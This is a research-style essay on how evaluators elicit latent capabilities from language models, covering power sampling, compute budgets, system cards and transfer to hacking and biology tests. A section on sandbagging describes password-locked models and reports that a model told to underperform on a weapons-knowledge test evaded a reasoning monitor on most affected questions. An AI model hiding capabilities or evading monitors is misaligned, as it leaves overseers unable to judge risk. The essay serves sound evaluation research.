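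Harding and Sharadin think the simple idea counts too many successes as capabilities, so they define capability in terms of "trying". A success counts only if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. One way to test this is to vary the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model that follows an instruction to always output 57 gets this sum right by coincidence. Memorised test answers are another kind of coincidence, and power sampling may be especially good at finding them, because a model tends to assign a high probability to the whole of a text it has memorised.

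The account still sets no limit on effort. A real model might solve a problem once in a billion attempts. Its outputs respond to the question, and with a perfect checker and enough attempts it would succeed reliably. Calling this a capability would be technically defensible but useless to an evaluator. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds a limit by defining capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and bounds on its input. It separates capability from assistance, which is a change in the input that makes the task easier.

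A latent capability is performance that ordinary use does not show but that a stated method can get from fixed weights, with a stated budget and stated outside information. The method includes the prompt, the sampler and any rule for choosing among answers. Outside information is anything about the task that does not come from the weights, such as a hint or a program that checks answers. Another team can try to reproduce the claim that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 74.8% on MATH500 with power sampling, about nine times the usual number of tokens and no checker, whereas the claim that it "can do competition mathematics" is too vague to test.

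Even a little outside information can improve a base model's results. Zhang and colleagues added about three points to a base model's AIME score with the opening word "Alright", a hint they took from the trained model. Without that model, an evaluator might have to try a great many openings and check the answers each one produced. The extra three points therefore count as latent only if the evaluator has a hint or a checker, and it would be misleading to say that the base model could reach them unaided.

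The definition concerns performance under stated conditions, which is narrower than what cognitive scientists call competence, the underlying capacity that explains performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, in which the model must predict what someone with mistaken information will think or do. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Conversely, *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a system may perform well through shortcuts while lacking the deeper competence. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often don't need to determine whether a model has that competence, since a shortcut that works reliably on the harmful task is also dangerous.

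### Four places a correct answer can be

How hard it is to elicit an answer depends on how the model spreads its probability over correct and incorrect outputs. The table gives four possibilities for a single question.

| Where the correct answers are | Example | What gets them out |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% of attempts are correct | Ordinary use |
| Rare, but likely as whole outputs | One correct output at 1%, and 990 wrong ones at 0.1% each | A sampler that favours likely outputs |
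| Rare, and no likelier than the wrong ones | Ten correct outputs and 990 wrong ones, all at 0.1% | Many attempts and a checker |
| Out of reach of any affordable search | One attempt in a billion is correct | Changing the weights |

Both of the middle examples have a naive success rate of 1%, so a simple test could not distinguish them, but the power distribution can. In one, a power of 4 raises the probability of the single correct output from 1% to 91%, because each wrong output goes from being ten times less likely than the correct one to 10,000 times less likely. In the other, all the outputs are equally likely, so raising their probabilities to a power leaves the success rate at 1%.

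An evaluator can still get the answer in that case by trying repeatedly. The model's pass@k is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which first reaches 95% at 299 attempts. But only about three of those 299 answers will be right, so the evaluator also needs a way to recognise them, such as an answer key or a set of software tests.

The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from failure. If a model fails 299 times in a row, the evaluator can rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million failures. An experiment can therefore show that a particular search did not find an answer, but it cannot show directly that the answer is reachable only by changing the weights.

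Zhang and colleagues' results on AIME show how hard it is to draw this line. With 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 30.0% of the 120 problems at least once, while its GRPO-trained version solved 40.0%. More attempts might have closed some of the gap. Their experiment with borrowed tokens suggests that sharpening would not have, because the tokens that mattered were often not the base model's most likely choices. The base model may still have sampled them occasionally.

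Fine-tuning a model can provide evidence about the original model's abilities. Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they argue that if a small amount of fine-tuning produces an ability, the original probably had it already. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by how much computation the fine-tuning takes. A short training run is weaker evidence that the original had the ability when the training data contains knowledge the original lacked, because even a short run can teach the model that knowledge.

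### What it costs to find a likely answer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of sharpening before Karan and Du's paper appeared. Computing the probability that a model gives to a finished output is easy, but finding the output with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. A model's weights can therefore give a correct answer a higher probability than any other output, even if ordinary sampling rarely produces it. Huang and colleagues propose this as one meaning of the "hidden knowledge" that researchers often attribute to language models.

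They measure the difficulty of the search with a coverage coefficient, which is the average over questions of

1 ÷ (probability of the model's most likely output)

If the most likely output has a probability of 1%, the coefficient is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, for some classes of models, any method that only draws outputs and looks up their probabilities needs a number of draws at least proportional to this coefficient. In the example with one correct output at 1%, an evaluator who drew 299 outputs and kept the most likely one would get the right answer 95% of the time. The search with a checker needed the same number of draws, but this method uses the model's own probabilities instead of a checker.

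For long answers, even the most likely output may have a tiny probability, and the coverage coefficient can grow exponentially with length. Practical samplers try to avoid this by building an answer in pieces. Huang and colleagues also prove that a training algorithm that deliberately explores unfamiliar outputs can avoid the dependence on coverage if the models have a suitable structure. In one simplified class of models, the improvement is exponential. The algorithm's only reward is the base model's own log-probability, so it needs no answer key. A sampler's failure to find an answer is therefore only weak evidence that the weights do not favour it.

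A different notion of coverage applies when a checker is available. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model with a reference that does the task well, and measures how often the reference gives an answer that the model is at least *N* times less likely to give. It proves that this frequency determines, up to constant factors, how far the model falls short of the reference when it makes about *N* attempts and a checker picks the best. The shortfall depends on the number of attempts, so there is no single amount of latent capability in the weights. In the paper's experiment on a graph-reasoning task, coverage could get worse during training even as the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. A good pretraining score is therefore an unreliable guide to what repeated attempts would find.

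Huang and colleagues tested a form of best-of-N selection that samples up to 50 answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest total probability. This beat sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding only for some. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 answers. In some cases more answers made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because the rule favoured short answers without enough reasoning. All the models had already been through some post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

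Nearly every model also gave a correct answer to most questions at least once in 50 attempts. This means very little for some of the tasks, because someone guessing at random among four options would almost certainly pick the right one within 50 tries. UNIFORM would too if it had only four tokens to choose from. The finding is informative for the mathematics problems with open-ended numerical answers, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

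### Whether the computation supplies the ability

One objection to the premise is that the ability comes from the sampler's computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives an analogy from cryptography. An encrypted message contains the sender's plans in the sense that unlimited computation could extract them, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns nothing. Computation can therefore create usable information, even though in the classical sense the information was already there. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar argument about synthetic training data. On this view, the answer was "already in the weights" in the same sense that the plans were already in the encrypted message.

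The sampler adds no information about the task, since it uses only the base model's own probabilities. Power sampling leaves UNIFORM useless, for example, because all outputs of a given length are equally likely and the power distribution over them is the same as the original. Researchers choose the power and the number of rewriting attempts, perhaps after looking at test scores, but a few settings shared across hundreds of questions can't contain many of the answers.

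Huang and colleagues make the same point about models that improve without outside feedback. A result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, implies that such a process cannot create information that was not already in the model, so any improvement must come from making existing information easier to use. They fine-tuned models on the models' own most likely answers, without using correct answers as training data. For Phi-3.5-mini, this raised accuracy on competition mathematics to 19% above greedy decoding, although reporting the best checkpoint from each run inflates this figure. The fine-tuned model could show the improvement in a single ordinary attempt, without repeating the extra computation for every question.

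The reply is correct as a claim about information, but not everything the weights determine is latent in them. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet a beginner who knows the rules still plays badly. Whether it is useful to call a capability latent depends on how much computation is needed to elicit it. Generating nine times as many tokens is practical, but searching through 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers is impossible. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) concludes that whether computation increases information depends on who observes or uses it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) includes computational limits among the reasons a model's performance may fall short of its competence.

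For risk assessment, it matters little whether we attribute a capability to the weights or to the sampler, because anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the sampler. The second premise therefore holds for the gains that power sampling produces, as long as the claim specifies the method and the compute it requires. This does not show that the rest of the gain from reinforcement learning was also latent. Training on correct answers uses outside information, and some of what it adds may be beyond the reach of any search of the original weights that uses a practical amount of compute.

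### When sharpening reveals an ability and when it hides one

Sharpening can make an ability easier or harder to see, depending on how the model spreads probability across its outputs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, with all of that 30% on one output and the other 70% divided equally among ten wrong outputs. At a power of 4, the correct output's weight is 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, while the wrong outputs together have 10 × 0.07⁴, or 0.00024, so accuracy rises from 30% to 97%.

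The other model spreads its correct 30% over ten outputs with 3% each. One wrong output has 20%, and ten other wrong outputs have 5% each. Raising each probability to the fourth power gives the correct outputs a combined weight of 10 × 0.03⁴, or 0.0000081. The most likely wrong output alone has a weight of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, nearly 200 times as much. Accuracy falls from 30% to 0.5%.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive the general rule. If P is the accuracy at the current power, then a small increase in the power changes accuracy at the rate

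P × (1 − P) × (average log-probability of correct outputs − average log-probability of wrong outputs)

The difference in brackets starts at about +1.5 for the model whose accuracy rises and −0.9 for the one whose accuracy falls. It can change sign as the power increases. At very high powers only the most likely outputs matter, so if the single most likely output is wrong, sharpening may raise accuracy at first and then lower it. If that output is right, the reverse can happen.

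The best power differs from question to question. Xiao and colleagues tested powers of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on 20 randomly chosen MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at 16, while another was already at 100% with a power of 2. Using a power of 4 throughout, as Karan and Du did, gave an average accuracy 17 percentage points lower than using the best power for each problem, and a power of 2 gave one 13 points lower. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the highest of five noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance, and choosing it requires the correct answers. Xiao and colleagues' method adjusts the power based on how well the sampled answers agree, and they report that it consistently beats a fixed power.

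Yang and colleagues give a related reason why a fixed power works unevenly. The power multiplies differences in log-probability, which are much larger on some problems than on others. The same power can therefore barely change the model's answers on one problem and make it give nearly the same answer every time on another.

Other methods can recover an ability that sharpening hides. In the example where accuracy falls to 0.5%, suppose the ten correct outputs all reach the same final answer, while each wrong output reaches a different one. The correct answer then gets 30% of the votes and the next most common answer 20%, so a majority vote over enough ordinary samples will almost always choose it. With a checker to identify correct answers, nine ordinary samples would be enough 96% of the time. After sharpening, reaching 95% would take more than 600 samples.

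Real effects are usually less extreme. In Zhang and colleagues' MATH500 test, the number of solved problems fell from 408 to 400. Milder sharpening can instead improve pass@k at large *k*, as Talwar and colleagues found for one model with a power of 1.5.

A power-sampling score is therefore a lower bound on what an evaluator can elicit, apart from sampling error and successes due to coincidence. It shows that the weights can reach that score with that budget, but a better method could reach a higher one. The model that scores 0.5% after sharpening would reach 96% with nine ordinary attempts and a checker. A model that deliberately hid an ability could make its correct answers so unlikely that sharpening would make them even less likely.

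## How much elicitation effort an evaluation needs

The argument's fourth premise is that evaluators elicit less capability from a model than power sampling would. This is plausible for someone who runs a base model once per question with a plain prompt, but much less plausible for the leading AI companies, which mostly test models already trained with reinforcement learning. Still, there is good evidence that even well-resourced evaluations can stop too early, for reasons that have little to do with the choice of sampler.

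### What each method requires

Elicitation methods differ in the access, outside information and computation they need.

| Method | What it needs besides the model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Knowledge of the task, perhaps a few worked examples | Very little |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature | Control over the sampler | None |
| Majority voting | Answers short enough to compare | One full attempt per vote |
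| Choosing the likeliest of several answers | Token probabilities | One full attempt per candidate |
| Power sampling | Token probabilities, and a way to restart from any point in a text | About 9 to 40 times the usual tokens |
| Repeated attempts with a checker | A way to recognise a correct answer | One full attempt per try |
| Long agent runs | Tools and a safe environment to use them in | Up to tens of millions of tokens per run |
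| Fine-tuning | Access to training, and example answers | A training run |
| Reinforcement learning | Access to training, practice tasks and a checker | A training run with many attempts per task |

Power sampling needs no example answers, checker or training. It does need token probabilities and the ability to restart generation from any point in the text, which anyone running the weights on their own computers has. An outside tester who can only exchange messages with a company's chatbot may have neither.

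Power sampling is therefore best suited to questions where nobody can check the answers and the answers are too long to vote on. Even there, a simpler method has nearly the same requirements. Generating several answers and keeping the most likely one gave about half the benefit of power sampling in Talwar and colleagues' test on a base model.

When a checker exists, repeated attempts are usually the stronger method. An evaluator always has some way to score answers, so they can calculate pass@k. Its relevance to misuse depends on whether the person misusing the model could also tell which attempt had worked. Someone attacking software finds out quickly, but a novice following a faulty laboratory procedure may not.

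### What power sampling costs

Each attempt by Karan and Du's sampler rewrites, on average, half of the text so far, so later blocks cost more than earlier ones. Adding up the rewritten tokens and dividing by the length of the answer gives approximately

token multiplier = (attempts per block × answer length) ÷ (4 × block length)

In the original experiment on MATH500, the sampler made 10 attempts per 192-token block and the average answer had 679 tokens, so the multiplier was 6,790 ÷ 768, or 8.8. Zhang and colleagues used a longer limit of 8,192 tokens, which gives 512-token blocks when divided into 16. An answer that fills all 16 blocks has a multiplier of 81,920 ÷ 2,048, or 40, and requires about 328,000 tokens. Keeping the original 192-token blocks at this length would raise the multiplier to 107.

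Most answers stop before the token limit. Qwen3-4B's ordinary answers to AIME problems averaged 3,248 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which implies that one power-sampled answer takes about as much computation as 16 ordinary ones. Sixteen ordinary attempts solved 30% of the 120 problems at least once, while power sampling averaged about 11% over the same four years of the contest. This comparison favours repeated attempts because it assumes the evaluator has a way to check answers. But an evaluator who does could find far fewer correct solutions by using the computation for power sampling instead.

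Evaluators can run power sampling with less compute. Karan and Du found that two rewriting attempts per block improved accuracy on MATH500 by 3 to 4 points over none, and that going from two attempts to ten, which takes five times as much compute, added at most about as much again. Ji and colleagues' faster sampler also cuts the time considerably.

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling on a set of questions generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO over a set of the same size, if GRPO makes eight attempts per question. Power sampling must generate that many tokens again for every new set of questions, whereas a trained model can answer them with ordinary sampling. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model to imitate power-sampled answers. For a large evaluation, this kind of training may achieve the same sharpening with less compute.

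### Why agents are harder to resample

In a mathematics problem, the text contains everything that has happened, so the sampler can cut a solution at token 300 and generate a new continuation. An agent also changes things outside its text. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to try to break into a test server, and the sampler then rewrites the run from step 41. By step 100 the agent may have deleted a log file, changed a password and crashed a service, and cutting the text undoes none of this. If the new step 41 tries the old password, it will fail because a discarded step changed it.

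To resample correctly, the evaluator has to restore the whole environment to its state after step 40. This means saving the files, running programs and open connections, for every machine in a simulated network, at every point where the sampler might cut. With 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, one run would need up to 160 restorations. If the agent has sent a message to a live outside service, restoration may be impossible.

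Another problem is that the model did not write the tool output, so the probability of that output should not count towards the probability of the run. If the sampler included it, it would favour commands with predictable results, including commands that do nothing. Independent attempts avoid both problems, because each needs only a fresh copy of the starting environment.

### What larger budgets reveal

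The best evidence that evaluations stop too early comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six post-trained models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and five without.

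The researchers deliberately used simple methods. They let each run continue for 5 to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. When a run became too long for the model to process at once, the model summarised the earlier part. It could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept submitting the same one. The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the study's limit.

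| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many disciplines | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
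| HealthBench (Hard) | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.7 ± 11.0 and 11.9 ± 10.4, and their FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than eight points.

The gains were small for different reasons. On SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already very large, and the study did not quite double it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports a larger gain from a lower starting budget, with performance on the two software benchmarks rising by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold, but every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. A model has little opportunity to test its answer in a medical conversation, as it could by running code in a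 software task.

Letting models submit more than once helped on all five benchmarks, including those where a longer run did not. The gain from the first submission to the best result ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and was 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not.

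The second figure still depends on a checker, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks, and on HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Someone without an answer key would not get the full benefit, although a small pilot suggested that another language model could recover much of it on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

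The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same budget. The ten runs solved far more of Humanity's Last Exam, 60.6% against 41.7%, when success in any run counted. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the gain was less than three points, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs. A test that allows many short attempts can therefore miss what a model would achieve in one long attempt.

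#### Cybersecurity tests

Cybersecurity matters most for the premise because its tests measure a dangerous capability directly. McFadyen and colleagues reported results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving at that limit. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

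AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. So there was no obvious budget to stop at, but each gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

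AISI also estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models it tested, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

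One such run is affordable. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. If power sampling multiplied this cost by 40, the average would be about $400, before the cost of restoring the environment. This estimate is rough because much of an agent run's cost comes from rereading earlier text. For the same $400, an evaluator could buy 40 independent runs or several much longer ones, and there is much better evidence that these help on hacking tasks than there is for power sampling.

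These results support a broader version of the fourth premise. Evaluators can substantially underestimate a model if they allow too few tokens or submissions. But the gains came from models already trained with reinforcement learning, and none required power sampling. An evaluator who responded to Karan and Du's paper by changing the sampler but kept a tight token limit would probably be fixing the smaller problem.

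### What laboratories test

The main objection to the fourth premise is that few serious evaluators rely on a single ordinary sample from a base model. System cards, the published reports on safety tests run before a model's release, show that developers usually test models at or near the end of training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers one set of weights released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has more safeguards than Mythos, which goes to vetted users. Unless otherwise noted, the evaluations use the final version of one or the other. Anthropic tested Mythos to judge the model's overall risk because Mythos better reflects the underlying capabilities. Outside evaluators may receive versions trained against harmful behaviour, versions without that training, or both.

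Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Unlike a base model, it has learned to be useful through post-training, but it has not learned to refuse. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, could run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version took part, but Anthropic judged that it was still far from able to run such an operation by itself.

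OpenAI deals with refusals partly through scoring. For its biology tests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an ordinary score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the ordinary score was 63.3%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, and the adjusted score was 90.0%, above it. The difference came from 16 questions that the model refused to answer or answered evasively.

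OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, which is right for refusals, since the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But better elicitation could still exceed it, because the adjustment doesn't correct any wrong answers. On 108 questions about finding errors in laboratory procedures, the adjusted score was 45.4% and the warning level was 54%. A method that corrected about ten wrong answers would have raised the score to the warning level. This would not have changed the outcome, because three of the four tests exceeded their warning levels and OpenAI already treats the model as having high biological capability.

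The company tried several elicitation methods, including different prompts and, where relevant, supporting software. It describes the results as a lower bound and says that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different software could reveal more capability.

Power sampling is likely to help models like these only a little, as Ji and colleagues found with the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model they tested. A result from one small mathematics model is weak evidence about the largest models, but it suggests that the original premise applies mainly to evaluators who test base models directly.

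Some evaluators do work with base models. A company may want an early warning while a model is still in training, and researchers often study base models that developers have released. They have better options than naive sampling, starting with worked examples in the prompt and a low temperature. If they have the weights, they can also fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did when it tested its gpt-oss open-weight models. Evaluators can reasonably add power sampling to these methods for tasks without a checker, but it is a poor substitute for them.

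### What published evaluations leave out

It is often hard to tell from a published score how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation. *Frontier Lag* used a language model to extract details from 18,574 academic papers published between 2022 and early 2026 that evaluate language models. It could also examine the full text of about a quarter of them.

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out a long chain of thought before answering. Among papers that tested such models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether the mode was on. Among papers whose model could use tools, only 5.6% disclosed in the full text whether it had access to them. Disclosure of prompting was more common, at 71.9%. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model.

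The audit measured what the papers disclosed, so it cannot show how many used weak methods. Some researchers may have elicited their models well without describing how. Either way, readers cannot work out how far a stronger effort might raise the score. The audit also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, rather than only about the models tested.

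To show how much the settings could matter, the audit starts with a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and removes advantages one at a time until the score falls to 9.9%. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because six of the nine steps are estimates from related results. The other three were measured, but they also switch to an older model, so they combine the effects of weaker elicitation and a weaker model.

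Most of these papers are about medicine, education, programming and similar fields, so their figures do not transfer to laboratories' tests for dangerous capabilities. The laboratories' tests have a milder form of the same problem. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM. All the reports covered some items less well, including detailed lists of elicitation conditions. A reader can therefore often tell that a laboratory tested a strong version of its model, but not whether another team could easily have got a higher score.

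### Models trained to hide an ability

All of this assumes that the model is not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on the test. Researchers have studied sandbagging by building models that hide a known ability, so they can check whether an elicitation method recovers it.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the standard design for testing elicitation methods in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good example answers was often enough. Even when the answers came from a much weaker model, fine-tuning on them made the locked model perform better than the model that had written them. The locked model cannot have learned the extra ability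 from those answers, so the training must have recovered an ability it already had.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover with a technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Careful prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task.

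Power sampling should do badly against a good password lock. Suppose that, without the password, a model gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The wrong answer is 200 times as likely as the correct one, and raising the probabilities to the power of 4 makes it 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times as likely. Exact power sampling would therefore practically never produce the correct answer, whereas ordinary sampling with a checker would find it after about a thousand attempts on average.

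An exception is possible if a model spreads its wrong answers over thousands of outputs. The correct answer might then still be the most likely one, and sharpening would expose it. But a lock that trains the model to imitate a weaker one makes specific wrong answers more likely than the correct one.

Fine-tuning works differently because it directly raises the probability of good answers, whatever it was before. Reinforcement learning can also do this if the model sometimes succeeds. If the model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts and makes 16 attempts per question, about 1.6% of these groups of 16 would contain a correct answer to reinforce. With a success rate of one in a billion, almost none would.

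Researchers have since looked for methods that need less training. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) adds random noise to the model. This normally makes a model perform worse, but it consistently improved models that had been prompted to underperform, presumably because the noise disrupted their sandbagging more than their ability.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) instead uses about 40 pairs of examples to compare a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it hides a capability, then applies the difference to restore the honest behaviour. This worked as well as fine-tuning, but the evaluator needs an example of the honest behaviour. For the password-locked models, this came from running them with the password, which an evaluator facing an unknown lock would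 not have. The method reached its limit on models with circuit breaking.

Present-day models can also deliberately underperform without special training. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. That is still far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it looks like the ordinary score of a slightly weaker model. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning identified fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had underperformed. Because the model was following instructions, these results are evidence of its ability to underperform but not of a tendency to do so. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if the model attempted it.

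## Whether results on mathematics carry over to dangerous tasks

Karan and Du's result applies to biological weapons or hacking only if the argument's third premise holds, that power sampling would help as much on dangerous tasks. No published study appears to have tested power sampling on a dangerous-capability benchmark. *Power-SMC* (2026), which introduced one of the faster samplers, is typical in using MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval and GSM8K (a set of simpler mathematics problems). Evaluators still tend to use ordinary sampling settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, ran its biology tests at each model's recommended sampling settings and highest reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens per response.

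The evidence on the third premise is therefore indirect. Power sampling might help with dangerous tasks that resemble mathematics, but we have little reason to expect similar gains on tasks that depend on specialist knowledge or on long interaction with a computer system.

### When likely answers are correct

Power sampling makes a model more accurate on a question only if its correct outputs tend to be more likely than its wrong ones. Even a small difference matters under the rule that Xiao and colleagues derived. Suppose the average log-probability of correct outputs stays 0.5 higher than that of wrong ones while the power rises from 1 to 4. The odds of a correct answer are then multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises accuracy from 30% to 66%. If the average for correct outputs is instead 0.5 lower, accuracy falls to 9%. If the two averages are equal, accuracy stays at 30% despite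 the extra computation.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) measured how an answer's likelihood relates to its correctness for models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. It used six benchmarks and eight sampling methods, including two power samplers. Within a benchmark, higher likelihood usually went with higher accuracy. The relationship was very strong on MATH500 and weaker on GPQA, general knowledge questions and MedQA. MedQA consists of medical exam questions and is probably the closest of the six benchmarks to a biology evaluation.

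That comparison mixes answers to different questions, but power sampling only affects the choice among answers to the same question. Suppose every answer to an easy question has a probability of one in a thousand and 90% of them are right, while every answer to a hard question has a probability of one in a million and 10% are right. Across the two questions, more likely answers are correct much more often. But all the answers to each question are equally likely, so raising their probabilities to a power doesn't change the accuracy on either question.

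Zenn and Geiping therefore also compared 32 answers to the same question. The correlation between likelihood and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500, the mathematics benchmark where power sampling had its best results. On the others, the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, so sharpening would help on some questions and hurt on others.

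This comparison may understate the relationship, because the researchers drew the 32 answers at low temperature, which leaves out most of the unlikely ones. But they also tested the power samplers directly, and these reliably found more likely outputs that were not reliably more accurate. No method consistently beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when the researchers chose its best setting with hindsight. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Talwar and colleagues found that most of their samplers' gains over low temperature disappeared on GPQA.

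Zenn and Geiping found that the link between likelihood and correctness was stronger on benchmarks where the model was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 for base models. A model's probabilities are therefore likely to be least informative when it seems to fail at a dangerous task, which is when evaluators most want to uncover a hidden ability.

Evaluators who have a model's weights could check whether the mathematics results are likely to carry over to a dangerous-capability test before running a power sampler on it. They already have graded attempts at each question, and they can compute the probability the model assigns to each one. If the correct attempts are no more probable than the wrong ones, power sampling is probably not worth using on that test.

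### Specialist and tacit knowledge

Many biology evaluations test for knowledge that only specialists have. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up through practice and rarely write down. Sharpening seems unlikely to help a model recall this knowledge, because the model learns probabilities from text, and a common misconception may appear in that text far more often than the correction.

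Suppose a model gives the usual but wrong textbook answer 45% of the time and the specialist's correct answer 20% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over other answers. At a power of 4, the specialist's answer falls below 4%, so more computation makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

Sharpening does help if the specialist's answer is already the most likely one, but for short answers a low temperature may work as well. If the output is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, raising its probability to the fourth power is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/4. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* always takes the model's most probable letter, which is equivalent to raising the power without limit. Power sampling could therefore improve on its scores only if the model reasoned before answering.

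Reasoning can help a model apply or combine facts it has learned, but it can't supply a laboratory detail that was missing from the training data. This may partly explain why longer runs in AISI's compute study helped a great deal with hacking exercises but barely helped with medical conversations.

### Multi-step reasoning

The premise is most plausible for problems that a model can work through in writing. Finding a flaw in code or breaking a weak cipher is similar to competition mathematics because the problem statement contains most of what the model needs, and a mistake at one step often disrupts later steps. The gains Karan and Du report on short programming problems also suggest that the effect extends beyond mathematics.

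Planning an experiment is less like this, because the right choice depends partly on knowing which consideration matters. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a small benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real drug-discovery and genomics projects. The agents saw the records that existed at the time and had to choose the next step. Biologists checked the tasks, and each answer was marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

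The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. This resembles the latent capability that the argument is about, but a hint adds outside information and requires someone who knows what to hint at. A sampler would have to find the missing consideration without help, which it would do only if the model assigned higher probability to plans that included it than to plans that did not. If the model rarely produces the consideration unprompted, it probably assigns lower probability to the plans that include it.

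### Long tasks with tools

In long agentic tasks, success depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a server's only weakness is in an unusual place. The model's most likely commands will be those that work on typical servers, so a sampler that favours them will keep trying the usual places. The server's response helps by showing the agent that its first guess was wrong, so it can try something else.

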